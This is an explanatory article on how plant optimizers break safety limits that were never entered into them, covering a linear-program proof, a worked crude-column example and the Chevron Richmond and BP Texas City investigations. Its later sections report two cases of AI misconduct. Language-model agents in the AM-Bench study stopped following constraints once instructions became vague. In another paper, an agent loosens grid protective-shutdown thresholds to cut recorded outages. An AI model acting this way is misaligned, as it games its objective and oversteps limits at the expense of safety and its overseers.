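# Unwritten safety constraints in industrial process optimization

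## How a plant is optimized and where its limits are recorded

Industrial process optimization means choosing a plant's operating settings, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, to earn the most money or use the least energy within a set of limits. Refineries and chemical plants leave much of this choice to an optimizer, meaning any software that chooses plant settings to maximize an objective within stated constraints. Safe operation can also depend on unwritten constraints, which are limits that nobody has entered into the software.

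Take the column that distills crude oil in a refinery. A furnace heats the crude, which then enters a tall steel column. The lighter part rises as vapor, condenses and leaves at the top, while the heavier part leaves at the bottom. Some of the condensed liquid goes back into the top of the column as reflux, and on its way down it washes heavy material out of the rising vapor. More heat and more reflux give cleaner products and a bigger fuel bill. (Real crude columns have several more products, drawn from the side. Two will do here.)

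### The control layers

Large plants divide control among layers, each slower than the one below it. The process-control researchers Reyes-Lúa and Skogestad put the typical timescales at seconds for basic regulation, minutes for supervisory control, hours for optimizing one part of the plant, a day for the whole site and weeks for scheduling.

The bottom layer consists of simple feedback loops. One of them measures the liquid level in the base of the column, compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and moves the outlet valve to shrink the difference. Most such loops are PID controllers, which compute the correction from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Each loop has one target, but engineers can make it respect a limit too by adding a selector, which passes on the larger or smaller of two signals. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active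 constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes a valve on an oil and gas well. The operator asks for a certain opening, a pressure controller computes the opening that would keep the well at its minimum pressure of 170 bar, and the selector passes on the smaller of the two. Skogestad calls it a myth that this kind of work needs a model-based optimizer, a belief that academics long held and that he shared until about ten years ago.

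Model predictive control sits above the control loops. It repeatedly predicts how the plant will behave over the next minutes or hours, chooses the best moves within limits, and sends new setpoints to the loops. It is useful where many variables interact. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) studies a refinery column where one predictive controller handles 47 variables.

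Real-time optimization works out where the column should be running. According to *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026), it acts every few hours or days, or when a price changes. The common method is to fit a model of the plant to the latest steady measurements, then solve that model for the most profitable steady state. Dake and colleagues trained two kinds of machine-learning model on data from a simulated vinyl acetate plant, and both reproduced the measurements accurately. But in the worst cases, the settings calculated as optimal lost close to 30% of the profit with one kind of model and over 50% with the other. The experiment was about profit and had no safety limit in it, but an optimizer often checks its limits against the same model that it uses to predict profit.

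The planning model sits higher still. The version in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Plant-Wide Refinery Planning Using Model Decomposition* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets how much of each crude oil to buy in each period, how much each unit processes and how to blend the products to maximize profit. *A production planning benchmark for real-world refinery-petrochemical complexes* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs such a model needs, including each unit's capacity and required feed quality. So a crude's acidity limits its purchase only if someone has entered an acidity specification.

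Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and feedback to maximize a numerical reward, can replace or assist any of these. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes applications in basic loops, setpoint scheduling and supply chains. Li and colleagues use it inside the planning model to price half-finished products.

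It also runs a real column at a Japanese plant of ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in a butadiene column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company replaced this manual control. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then ran it for six months in advisory mode, in which the software only recommends settings and people decide whether to enter them. It has controlled the column directly for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reported that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article, so the whole account comes from interested parties.

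### The problem an optimizer solves

Nearly all of this software solves some version of one problem:

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is the list of settings that the optimizer is free to choose. If the column's feed rate and pressure are fixed, there are two: the reflux and the heat. The objective f(x) is profit. Skogestad, in *Plantwide process control*, a set of lecture slides, writes it for a distillation column as

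f = p_D·D + p_B·B − p_F·F − p_V·V

where D and B are the flows of top and bottom product, F is the feed, V is the vapor flow (a stand-in for energy) and each p is a price or a cost per unit. The constraints g(x) are a list of quantities that must not rise above zero. One of them is V − V_max. Above V_max the vapor rises so fast that liquid can no longer drain down the column, a condition called flooding, and the separation fails. Others cap the impurity in each product or keep the pressure and the flows within a range. A reinforcement-learning controller adds up reward over time instead of computing one steady profit, but it too has an objective and whatever limits its designers wrote down.

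A constraint is active when the most profitable setting lies on it. Which constraints are active depends on prices. Skogestad analyzes two columns in series with five constraints between them. As the feed rate and energy price vary, he finds eight regions, each with its own set of active constraints. When energy is cheap, for example, it pays to run both columns at their maximum vapor flow. A plant can therefore go for years without reaching a particular limit and then, after fuel prices change, operate at that limit every day.

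No controller can hold a variable exactly on a limit, so engineers place the setpoint a little inside it. Skogestad calls this distance the back-off. Suppose a product must be at least 95% pure and goes straight to the customer. If the purity measurement may be off by one percentage point and imperfect control adds a variation of two, the setpoint has to be 98%. Tighter control reduces the variation, so the setpoint can move closer to 95%. Much of the financial benefit of advanced control comes from moving setpoints closer to their limits in this way.

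### Where limits are recorded

The limits are recorded in several places, which different people maintain for different purposes. US law sets a minimum for what must be written down. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the eCFR (the online version of US federal regulations), requires employers who handle such chemicals to compile written safety information, including safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and an evaluation of what happens outside them. *Process Safety Management Definitions*, on the blog netzero2050, explains that designers supply these limits for a new plant and that the limits are later revised in light of operating experience.

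The operating procedures must also state limits, the consequences of operating outside them, and the steps for returning within them. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current. In a hazard study, a team works through the process and asks what could go wrong. At least one member must have experience with that process, and a team must update the study at least every five years.

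Other limits are built into equipment. An alarm alerts an operator, who decides how to respond, when a measurement crosses a set value. An interlock is an independent automatic device that shuts down or blocks equipment at a fixed limit. On the crude column, one might cut the fuel to the furnace if the flow of oil through its tubes drops too low. Both work regardless of what the optimizer does. ENEOS kept its alarms and interlocks active and also put rule-based limits on the learned controller (methods for keeping such a controller safe while it learns are a separate research field). But alarms and interlocks act only once a variable reaches the set value, and they cover only what somebody chose to measure.

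Corrosion engineers keep another list, called integrity operating windows, of limits on the process variables that affect how fast pipes and vessels deteriorate. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives the usual classes: rapid deterioration typically follows within hours to days of crossing a critical limit, but takes weeks to months or longer after crossing a standard limit. Another class, informational, covers variables that engineers only watch for long-term damage.

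Finally, limits are recorded in the optimizer's own configuration, the only list it uses in its calculation. The predictive controller for the column that Vargan and colleagues studied has 58 high and low limits. Each can have two values, an "ideal" one from the technical documentation and a "real" one that operators have set temporarily, usually to steady the plant during a disturbance. The American rule lists what the safety information and the procedures must contain, but neither list includes an optimizer's configuration, so someone has to check that the configuration agrees with the documents.

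Management of change is the formal review that a plant must carry out before altering its materials, equipment, conditions or procedures. Under the American rule, the review must address the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, any new procedures, how long the change will last and who authorizes it. The employer must then inform and train the people affected and update the documents. A "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification, is exempt.

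Installing an optimizer on the crude column would presumably count as a change of technology. It is less clear whether the setpoint changes it then makes would count as changes too. Running outside the documented range calls for a review, as the netzero2050 blog notes, but on a plain reading of the rule, moving a setpoint within that range changes no chemical, equipment or procedure. The optimizer could therefore take the column to a combination of temperature, pressure and feed at which it has never run, with each variable inside its documented limits, without anyone having to sign off.

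### Four kinds of unwritten constraint

An unwritten constraint is a limit that safe operation depends on but that is missing from the optimizer's list of constraints. In symbols, the column is safe only if g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) ≤ 0, but the optimizer has only g. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015) defines a similar concept, the "hidden constraint", as one not explicitly known to the solver, and lists "unknown", "unspecified" and "forgotten" as other names for it. Violating a hidden constraint usually makes the simulation crash or return an error. A plant optimizer that violates h may get no such signal, since its model can still return a normal profit figure.

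A limit is "unwritten" here if it is missing from the optimizer's list, even if it is documented elsewhere in the plant. This section distinguishes four situations because they differ in who, if anyone, could supply the missing limit.

Operators sometimes follow safety limits that nobody has written down. Operators of the crude column, for example, might reduce the heat whenever oil comes from one particular storage tank, because that tank has sent water into the column before and water flashing to steam can wreck the trays inside. Such a habit sometimes shows up in the configuration as a limit set tighter than its documented value. Vargan and colleagues built a tool, now in use at the refinery, that ranks limits by their multipliers, the extra profit the optimizer would gain for each unit a limit was loosened. At one point in their data it listed seven limits, of which operators had tightened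 three: from 369 to 368, from 326 to 316 and from 195 to 191.5, in each variable's own units. The tool recommended restoring the documented value for all three. That will often be right, because operators do forget to undo temporary settings. But the calculation doesn't account for why an operator tightened a limit. If the limit was guarding against something that nobody had written down, following the recommendation erases the only trace of it.

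Integrity operating windows are a likely source of limits that are **recorded in a document but absent from the optimizer**. In a 2020 article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the metallurgist Jerold Danis gives two examples from crude columns. Acidic conditions at the top of the column can cause rapid corrosion, and more sulfur in the feed can speed up corrosion wherever the metal is hotter than 260 °C. If an optimizer raised the temperature while the planning model selected crude with more sulfur, both changes would move the plant toward the sulfur limit. Danis sets out ten steps for putting such limits into practice, including sampling, laboratory tests, regular meetings and staff training, but none is to enter the limits in the control or optimization software. This suggests that no one is clearly responsible for entering them, though it doesn't prove that refineries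 leave them out.

**Some limits go unrecorded because the old controller was too slow or cautious for anyone to need them.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that a column floods at a vapor flow of 100 and that the old controller let the flow wander by 8 either way. Operators would keep the setpoint at about 92. With a predictive controller that lets the flow wander by only 2, they could raise it to 98. Now suppose that weeks of running above 95 slowly shake the trays loose. Under the old controller, the flow passed 95 only for moments at a time, so nobody had reason to discover this. Richard McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation, quoted in Hebert (2012), *Under the Hood with MPC*, says that predictive control removes the operators' "safety cushion", which "keeps the process away from its real constraints". He sees this as a benefit and attributes the cushion to fatigue, inexperience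 and having too many units to watch. This is one integrator's view, but if he is right about the effect, the cushion also protected the plant from any limit that lay inside it.

**Some limits are unknown to everyone until conditions change.** Danis notes that many refinery units now run at higher throughput than their designers intended, on feeds that differ significantly from the original design. Crudes have brought more sulfur and naphthenic acid over the past few decades, and light shale oils can contribute to unexpected corrosion. On the crude column, such a change may well begin with the planning model, when a cheap crude meets every listed specification but contains something that none of them covers. Interviewing the operators beforehand would not have revealed the limit. Danis recommends a detailed review after every turnaround (a planned shutdown for maintenance) to check whether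 inspectors found unexpected damage that calls for a new operating window. By then the column may have been running past the limit for a year or more. Even after the corrosion engineers write down the new window, it is missing from the optimizer until someone enters it there too.

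## Why an optimizer breaks a limit it was not given

An optimizer breaks an unwritten limit when the most profitable setting lies outside it, because the software will find that setting and recommend it. If the most profitable setting lies within the limit, leaving the limit out does no harm, at least until prices or equipment change.

### The proof

A setting is allowed if it meets the written limits, g(x) ≤ 0, and safe if it also meets the unwritten one, h(x) ≤ 0. P_allowed is the highest profit among allowed settings, and P_safe is the highest among safe ones.

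1. The allowed settings include all the safe ones, so P_allowed is at least as high as P_safe.
2. Suppose it is higher. The optimizer, which has only g, returns an allowed setting that earns P_allowed.
3. No safe setting earns more than P_safe. The optimizer's setting does, so it is unsafe. Since it meets all the written limits, the limit it breaks must be h.

This holds for every optimum of the shortened problem, so a better algorithm or a different starting point won't help. It also holds whatever the shape of the profit function or the limits. Any allowed setting that earns more than P_safe breaks the unwritten limit, even if it isn't an optimum.

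If the highest profit is the same with and without the safety limit, the best safe setting is still optimal when the limit is left out. The omission is then harmless for now, unless several settings tie for that profit and the software returns an unsafe one.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the search for the best reinforcement learning controller as a linear program, a problem whose objective and limits are all straight-line functions. The variables record how often the controller visits each state and takes each action there. The paper is about faulty rewards, but the three steps above apply unchanged if a designer leaves out a limit on those frequencies.

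In *The Diet Problem*, a humorous account written some forty years after the events, Dantzig (1990) describes an early case in which he used a computer to plan his own diet. He had invented the simplex method, still a standard way to solve linear programs, and in the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight. He had the computer choose from over 500 foods to make him feel as full as possible on under 1,500 calories a day, measuring fullness as a food's weight minus its water. One menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next menu called for two pounds of bran. When he capped bran, the menu called for two pounds of blackstrap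 molasses. Anyone who has added limits to a model one at a time will recognize this pattern.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts leave out most contingencies, and people fill the gaps using the norms and institutions around them. An operator told to "raise the throughput" fills in many unstated limits in the same way, but a linear program uses only the objective and constraints it is given.

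Language models have read a lot about human norms, but in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) this general knowledge was a poor substitute for missing rules. *AM-Bench* gave language-model agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and then made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. When the constraints were vague or missing, the agents completed only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions, but their compliance with the original constraints fell by 73 points. Checking only whether the tasks were finished would have caught almost none of this drop. The benchmark deliberately included tools that broke the constraints, so the size of the drop wouldn't carry over to a plant.

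### What the optimizer gains

Multipliers, the extra profit per unit of loosening, appear in the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which solvers use to check that they have reached an optimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give them for minimizing a cost. For maximizing a profit f(x) under limits g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0 and so on, with multipliers λ₁, λ₂ and so on, they become:

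- The setting meets every limit: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0.
- No multiplier is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0.
- A limit that is not active has a multiplier of zero: λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0.
- The slopes balance: ∇f(x) = λ₁∇g₁(x) + λ₂∇g₂(x) + …

∇f is the list of rates at which profit rises with each setting, and ∇gᵢ is the same list for limit i. The last condition means that any small change in the settings that raises profit also breaks an active limit.

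None of the four conditions involves h, so a solver can satisfy them to ten decimal places and report "optimal" at a setting that wrecks the column. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in optimization models written by language models, gives an example from inventory planning. If the code omits the equation linking one period's stock to the next, the solver can meet demand with stock that does not exist, and the result still looks like a solution to the intended problem.

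The size of the gain has an upper bound if the problem is convex. This means, roughly, that profit shows constant or diminishing returns and that the region within the limits has no dents. (The bound also needs some setting to lie strictly inside all the limits, or all the limits to be straight lines.) Let x_safe be the best safe setting, with multipliers λᵢ on the written limits and μ on the unwritten one, and let x* be the optimizer's choice. In a convex problem x_safe maximizes not only profit among safe settings but also the combined quantity f − Σλᵢgᵢ − μh among all settings. At x_safe the multiplier terms are zero, by the third condition, so

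f(x*) − Σλᵢgᵢ(x*) − μh(x*) ≤ f(x_safe).

Since x* meets the written limits, each term −λᵢgᵢ(x*) is zero or positive. Removing them can only lower the left side, which leaves

f(x*) − f(x_safe) ≤ μ · h(x*).

The apparent gain is at most the multiplier times the size of the violation. It is called apparent because the profit figure leaves out any damage the limit was meant to prevent. An auditor can treat an unexpectedly large gain as a warning sign. The bound can fail in the many real plants that are not convex, for instance where a reaction rate curves sharply with temperature. The three-step proof does not depend on the bound.

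### A worked example

Suppose engineers can raise the crude column's feed by x and its furnace temperature by y above a base case, where x and y are in convenient units and cannot be negative. Here x refers only to the feed, no longer to the whole list of settings. Profit is 100x + 40y. The written limits are x ≤ 20, y ≤ 30 and x + y ≤ 40. Operators also keep x + 2y ≤ 50, say because the furnace tubes clog with carbon when they run both hot and heavily loaded, but nobody has entered this rule into the optimizer.

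In a linear program at least one optimum lies at a corner of the allowed region, so checking the corners is enough.

| Corner (x, y) | Profit at 100x + 40y | Profit at 40x + 100y | x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | 2,000 | 800 | 20 |
| (20, 20) | 2,800 | 2,800 | 60 |
| (10, 30) | 2,200 | 3,400 | 70 |
| (0, 30) | 1,200 | 3,000 | 60 |

At the first set of prices, the optimizer picks (20, 20) and earns 2,800. This makes x + 2y equal to 60, which breaks the operators' rule by 10. Operators who follow the rule also take the feed to 20, but they can then raise the temperature by only 15, and they earn 2,600.

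The KKT conditions give the multiplier on their rule. At (20, 15) the active limits are x ≤ 20, whose slopes are (1, 0), and x + 2y ≤ 50, whose slopes are (1, 2). The slopes of profit are (100, 40), so

(100, 40) = λ(1, 0) + μ(1, 2).

The second number gives μ = 20 and the first then gives λ = 80. The optimizer's extra 200 is the multiplier, 20, times the violation, 10. (Researchers can also work backwards from the operators' choice to infer the rule.)

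The match is exact because each unit of loosening between 50 and 60 adds the same gain. With a stricter rule, x + 2y ≤ 15, operators would run at (15, 0) for 1,500, and the multiplier would be 100. The optimizer would still go to (20, 20), violating the rule by 45, so the bound on the gain would be 4,500. The actual gain would be only 1,300, because the feed reaches its limit after the first five units and further loosening adds much less.

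A missing limit also distorts the multipliers on the limits that are present. When operators keep to their rule, x + y ≤ 40 isn't active and loosening it earns nothing, but at (20, 20) the optimizer gives it a multiplier of 40. The optimizer also undervalues the feed limit, giving it a multiplier of 60 when loosening it would earn those operators 80 a unit. Ranking limits by multiplier, as Vargan and colleagues did for their refinery, can therefore send engineers to the wrong piece of equipment.

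If the operators' rule were y ≤ 25 instead, the optimizer's choice of (20, 20) at the first prices would satisfy it, and nobody would notice that the optimizer lacked the rule. If profit then became 40x + 100y, the optimizer would move to (10, 30), exceeding the limit by 5. Profit there would be 3,400, compared with 3,100 at (15, 25), the best safe setting.

The move is also abrupt. If the value of feed is held at 100 while the value of temperature rises from 40, the optimizer stays at (20, 20) until the two values are equal, then jumps to a temperature ten degrees higher. Years of trouble-free running at the old prices would be weak evidence of what happens next.

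### When the objective leaves out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result from stronger assumptions. Their "human" stands for any designer and their "robot" for any optimizer. The state of the world has several attributes, and the human's utility strictly increases with each one. The attributes compete for a shared resource, represented by a constraint function that also strictly increases with each attribute and cannot exceed zero. Each attribute has a lower bound. The robot's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving this objective until it reaches its best possible value or, if there is none, grows without bound.

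For the crude column, the attributes might be throughput, product purity, remaining tube life and distance from flooding, with only the first two in the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose tube life ended above its floor. The robot could then give up a little tube life and use the shared resource this frees to increase throughput. That would raise the objective, so the process had not settled at its optimum. They call this result unsurprising and note that it may not be a bad outcome, since the floor may be tolerable.

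The second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. Under some further technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to make these sets compact. In the paper's illustration, a content recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimizing any two of them raises total utility for a while, but it then levels off and falls below where it started.

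Whether this result applies to a plant depends mostly on whether every attribute trades off against every other. The rule y ≤ 25 shows that this assumption can fail, because following the rule costs nothing at the first prices. Plants also limit how far utility can fall. In the worked example, the written limits alone keep x + 2y from exceeding 70, and on a real column an interlock may stop the process sooner. "Arbitrarily low utility" therefore should not be taken literally for a refinery, though utility can still fall far enough to include a ruptured furnace tube.

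Their first remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is for the human to review the state of the world at fixed intervals and either change the objective, leave it alone or switch the robot off. Review alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before the first review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is "efficient", meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only as much as gains in its objective require. The human then chooses an objective made of the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and small improvements in that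 objective are guaranteed to increase the human's utility. The robot has to move slowly enough for the human to update the objective in time.

Combining both remedies leads all the way to the true optimum, in theory. They concede that each is hard to implement.

Advisory mode only partly matches the second remedy. Operators who reject a bad recommendation do roughly what the model requires, but in the model the human sees the whole state at every review, and operators can't see tube life on a screen. If inspectors measure it only at a turnaround, operators who review recommendations every shift would approve each small step that shortened it.

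### Where the argument weakens

A weak optimizer may stop before it reaches the unwritten limit. In the worked example, the proof guarantees a violation only for settings that earn more than 2,600, so software that accepts 90% of the best profit could stop at a safe setting. It could also stop at (16, 24), which earns 2,560 and breaks the rule by 14.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) present a model in which random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid and aims to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. The paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law: with the right amount of optimization pressure, an imperfect objective can do better than no optimization. The theorem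 shows that such an amount exists, but it doesn't help an engineer find it.

This defense matters little in plants. Solvers for linear programs routinely find the exact optimum, so it applies mainly to learned controllers that are still learning. A plant that replaces its optimizer with a better one may also lose the defense without warning and start breaking a limit, even though nobody has changed the configuration.

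When an objective is nearly flat, a small gain can carry as much danger as a large one. If the rule is again y ≤ 25 but profit is 100x + 101y, the optimizer goes to (10, 30) and earns 4,030, while the best safe setting earns 4,025. It breaks the rule by the same 5 units as before, for a gain of 5 instead of 300. If x and y are equally profitable per unit, every setting on the line from (20, 20) to (10, 30) ties for best, half of that line is unsafe, and the point returned depends on the algorithm. Multipliers also become unreliable. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, warns that the usual method of computing them can mislead, and that the optimal solution it starts from may not be unique. But staying safe gives up little profit when the objective is flat, so even a slight preference for familiar settings would outweigh a gain of 5.

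Some omitted limits follow from the written ones. In the example, x + 2y can never exceed 70, so a rule of x + 2y ≤ 70 would be redundant, and no change in prices could make the optimizer break it. Leaving it out is normal practice. But suppose new furnace tubes allow engineers to raise the temperature limit from 30 to 40. At the second set of prices, the optimizer moves to (0, 40), where x + 2y is 80, above the omitted limit of 70. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) points out that nobody can tell a negligent omission from a deliberate one from the model alone. An engineer who drops a redundant limit therefore needs to record why, or the next engineer will have no reason to put it back.

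### Violations that come from model error

Before the bouillon cubes, Dantzig's computer had prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water, which made it extremely filling by his measure. Correcting that number would have fixed the problem.

A plant can also exceed a limit the optimizer was given if the model underestimates the limited quantity. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) notes that a plant run at the optimum of an inaccurate model always performs below its own optimum and may also violate constraints. An optimum often lies exactly on a limit, with no slack for even a small error, and the back-off provides that slack.

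Good predictions on average do not remove the risk. Dake and colleagues trained their models of a simulated plant on data that covered the whole region the optimizer could search. They trained each kind of model 20 times from different random starting points, but the copies' predictions were too similar to reveal a problem. Of six cases that passed the usual checks, five were useless for optimization. The sixth had learned from direct measurements of the reaction rates, which a plant would not normally have.

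Measurements can correct this kind of error. In modifier adaptation, the software compares each measured quantity with its prediction and adds the difference to the prediction before solving again. Suppose the limit x + y ≤ 40 stands for a cooling load, but the true load is x + 1.1y. At (20, 20) the model predicts 40 and the measured load is 42. The software adds 2 to the predicted load, solves again and moves to (20, 18), where the true load is 39.8. After a few more rounds it settles near (20, 18.2), where the true load is about 40.

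*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) is stricter, because the first overshoot may destroy the plant. It restricts each move using upper bounds on how quickly the constraints can change, so the plant stays within its hard limits on the way to the optimum.

Both methods work only on limits the software has been given. At (20, 18.2) the cooling load is correct, but x + 2y is still about 56, above the operators' limit of 50. Measurements can't close that gap, because the software has no prediction of x + 2y to compare them with and no limit on it to correct. A more accurate model can't close it either, because it only helps the optimizer find the best setting within its given limits more reliably.

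## What accident investigations show about unwritten limits

Engineers and managers can take a plant past an unwritten limit without using an optimizer. Three reports by the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents describe how this happened at two refineries and a pesticide plant. None of the reports identifies optimization software as a cause, so we can't use them to estimate how often optimizers cause accidents. They do show in detail where each limit was recorded, if anywhere, and who knew about it.

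### Chevron Richmond, 2012

On August 6, 2012, a pipe burst on the crude column of Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The pipe carried light gas oil, a product drawn from the side of the column, at about 640 °F (338 °C). The oil formed a vapor cloud that engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 escaped, but some 15,000 people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) attributes the failure to sulfidation, the corrosion that Jerold Danis warned about in crude columns.

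Sulfidation is a reaction between iron and the sulfur compounds in crude oil. It happens between roughly 450 and 800 °F and speeds up with more heat or sulfur. The reaction leaves a scale on the inside of the pipe, which protects the metal underneath if the steel contains enough chromium. The Richmond pipe was carbon steel, which has very little. Silicon matters too, since carbon steel with less than 0.10% can corrode up to sixteen times faster than steel with more. The section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow just upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned far less.

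Chevron kept to its written limit on the total sulfur in the blended feed, but the sulfur content of the refinery's crudes still rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012 as it used more foreign crude. The Board notes that refineries increasingly buy cheap "opportunity crudes", which are often high in sulfur, and that crude can make up 90% of a refinery's operating costs. The temperature at which the gas oil left the column also rose, from 625 °F in 1992 to 680 °F in 2002. The designers could use carbon steel for the pipe because the original design included equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds, from this stream. The refinery took that equipment out of service in 1991 but kept the pipe.

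The corrosion rate therefore depended on the sulfur in the feed, the hydrogen sulfide in that one stream, the temperature and the silicon in each length of pipe, but the written limit covered only the sulfur in the feed. In the earlier notation, g was a cap on total sulfur and h was a cap on the corrosion rate, and the refinery could stay well within g while breaking h. An optimizer given the same sulfur cap and prices would probably have selected the same crude.

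When Chevron installed the pipe in 1976, its wall was 0.322 inches thick. By 2002 it had lost about 33% of that. Over the next ten years it lost a further 57% of the original thickness near the point where it burst, more than four times the earlier yearly rate. Part of the difference may come from comparing the worst spot in 2012 with a wider area in 2002. The refinery discarded such pipe when the wall thinned to 0.14 inches. From 2002, the pipe would have taken about 18 years to reach that thickness at the average rate of its first 26 years, but only about four at the rate of the following decade.

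Management of change should have caught this, but it failed in a different way for each change. The refinery did not review the retirement of the hydrogen sulfide equipment. It reviewed new crudes for general operating issues but not for sulfidation. It never reviewed the slow rise in sulfur as a separate change, presumably because the rise didn't happen on any particular day and the blend always stayed within its limit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this last omission broke an industry inspection standard. The state regulator issued 17 citations over the fire, but none for this omission.

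Several people at Chevron knew that the pipe was at risk. In August 2002 an employee studying corrosion in the crude unit noticed that the temperature had risen and recommended more inspection. The unit's inspector then had the line X-rayed. In a request for new pipe, he or she reported that the line was running at 641 to 650 °F, above the 550 °F limit for carbon steel in that service, so the missing limit did exist in writing. The inspector estimated that the line had four years left. Management called the work "a save" but left the thinned section in place at the 2007 turnaround.

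Over ten years, staff made at least six recommendations to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with a better alloy. In 2006 a team of five specialists asked for a complete inspection, but the refinery instead fitted monitoring probes to a different segment. In 2007 it replaced the pipe downstream of the pumps but not the pipe upstream. After 2009 the refinery's own materials group ranked the line as high risk and asked for a replacement. Managers refused because thickness readings indicated that the pipe would last until the next turnaround, and they refused again before the 2011 turnaround. The data supporting their decisions came mainly from elbows, which usually contain more silicon and corrode more slowly. The thinned section was not measured again because nobody had entered it in the inspection database in 2002.

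The team that did the hazard study for this line also missed the danger. It considered a leak or rupture but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron's hazard reviews identified this sort of damage only if a participant happened to know about it. The teams did not usually consult corrosion experts, and the company's metallurgists took no part in the crude unit's study. In 2009 the team answered the county checklist question "Use corrosion resistant material?" by saying that the piping had a conservative wall thickness and an appropriate allowance for corrosion.

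To make the expertise a requirement, the Board asked Chevron to have a diverse team of qualified people review every way the process could damage its pipes and vessels. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, Chevron finished these reviews at all its US refineries in December 2016. The reviews should make sulfidation much harder to overlook, and their findings could help set integrity operating windows. But neither the recommendation nor Danis's ten steps includes entering the resulting limits in control or planning software.

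Two other Chevron refineries had pipe damage similar to Richmond's. In 2002 a pipe failed in the same way at the Salt Lake City refinery after 30 years of regular monitoring that met industry standards. The temperature in that line had risen by more than 170 °F over the life of the unit, and for the last two years it was beyond the range of the instrument that measured it. After the Richmond fire, staff at a nearly identical refinery in El Segundo checked the corresponding stretch of pipe and found significant thinning.

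### BP Texas City, 2005

At Richmond, the people who knew the limit couldn't get their managers to act on it. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the operators followed unwritten rules that contributed to the danger.

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower filled to the top, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack. The liquid formed a vapor cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

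The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compared the written startup procedure with computer records of 19 startups over five years, including the fatal one. The procedure told operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level instrument read 50%, or about 6.5 feet, and to leave the outlet valve in automatic to hold the level there. The instrument covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. Above that, operators had no ready way to tell how much liquid was in the tower.

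| Written instruction or alarm setting | What happened in the 19 startups |
|---|---|
| Fill the tower to a 50% reading | The level went above the instrument's range in 15, and stayed there for over an hour in 8 |
| Pressure alarm at 32 psi | The pressure exceeded it in 14 |
| Heat the liquid returning from the furnace to 275 °F | Most went above this, and 5 went above 290 °F |
| Heat it by no more than 50 °F an hour | Most exceeded 100 °F an hour, and 6 exceeded 150 °F an hour |

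In only one startup did operators keep both the level within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limit.

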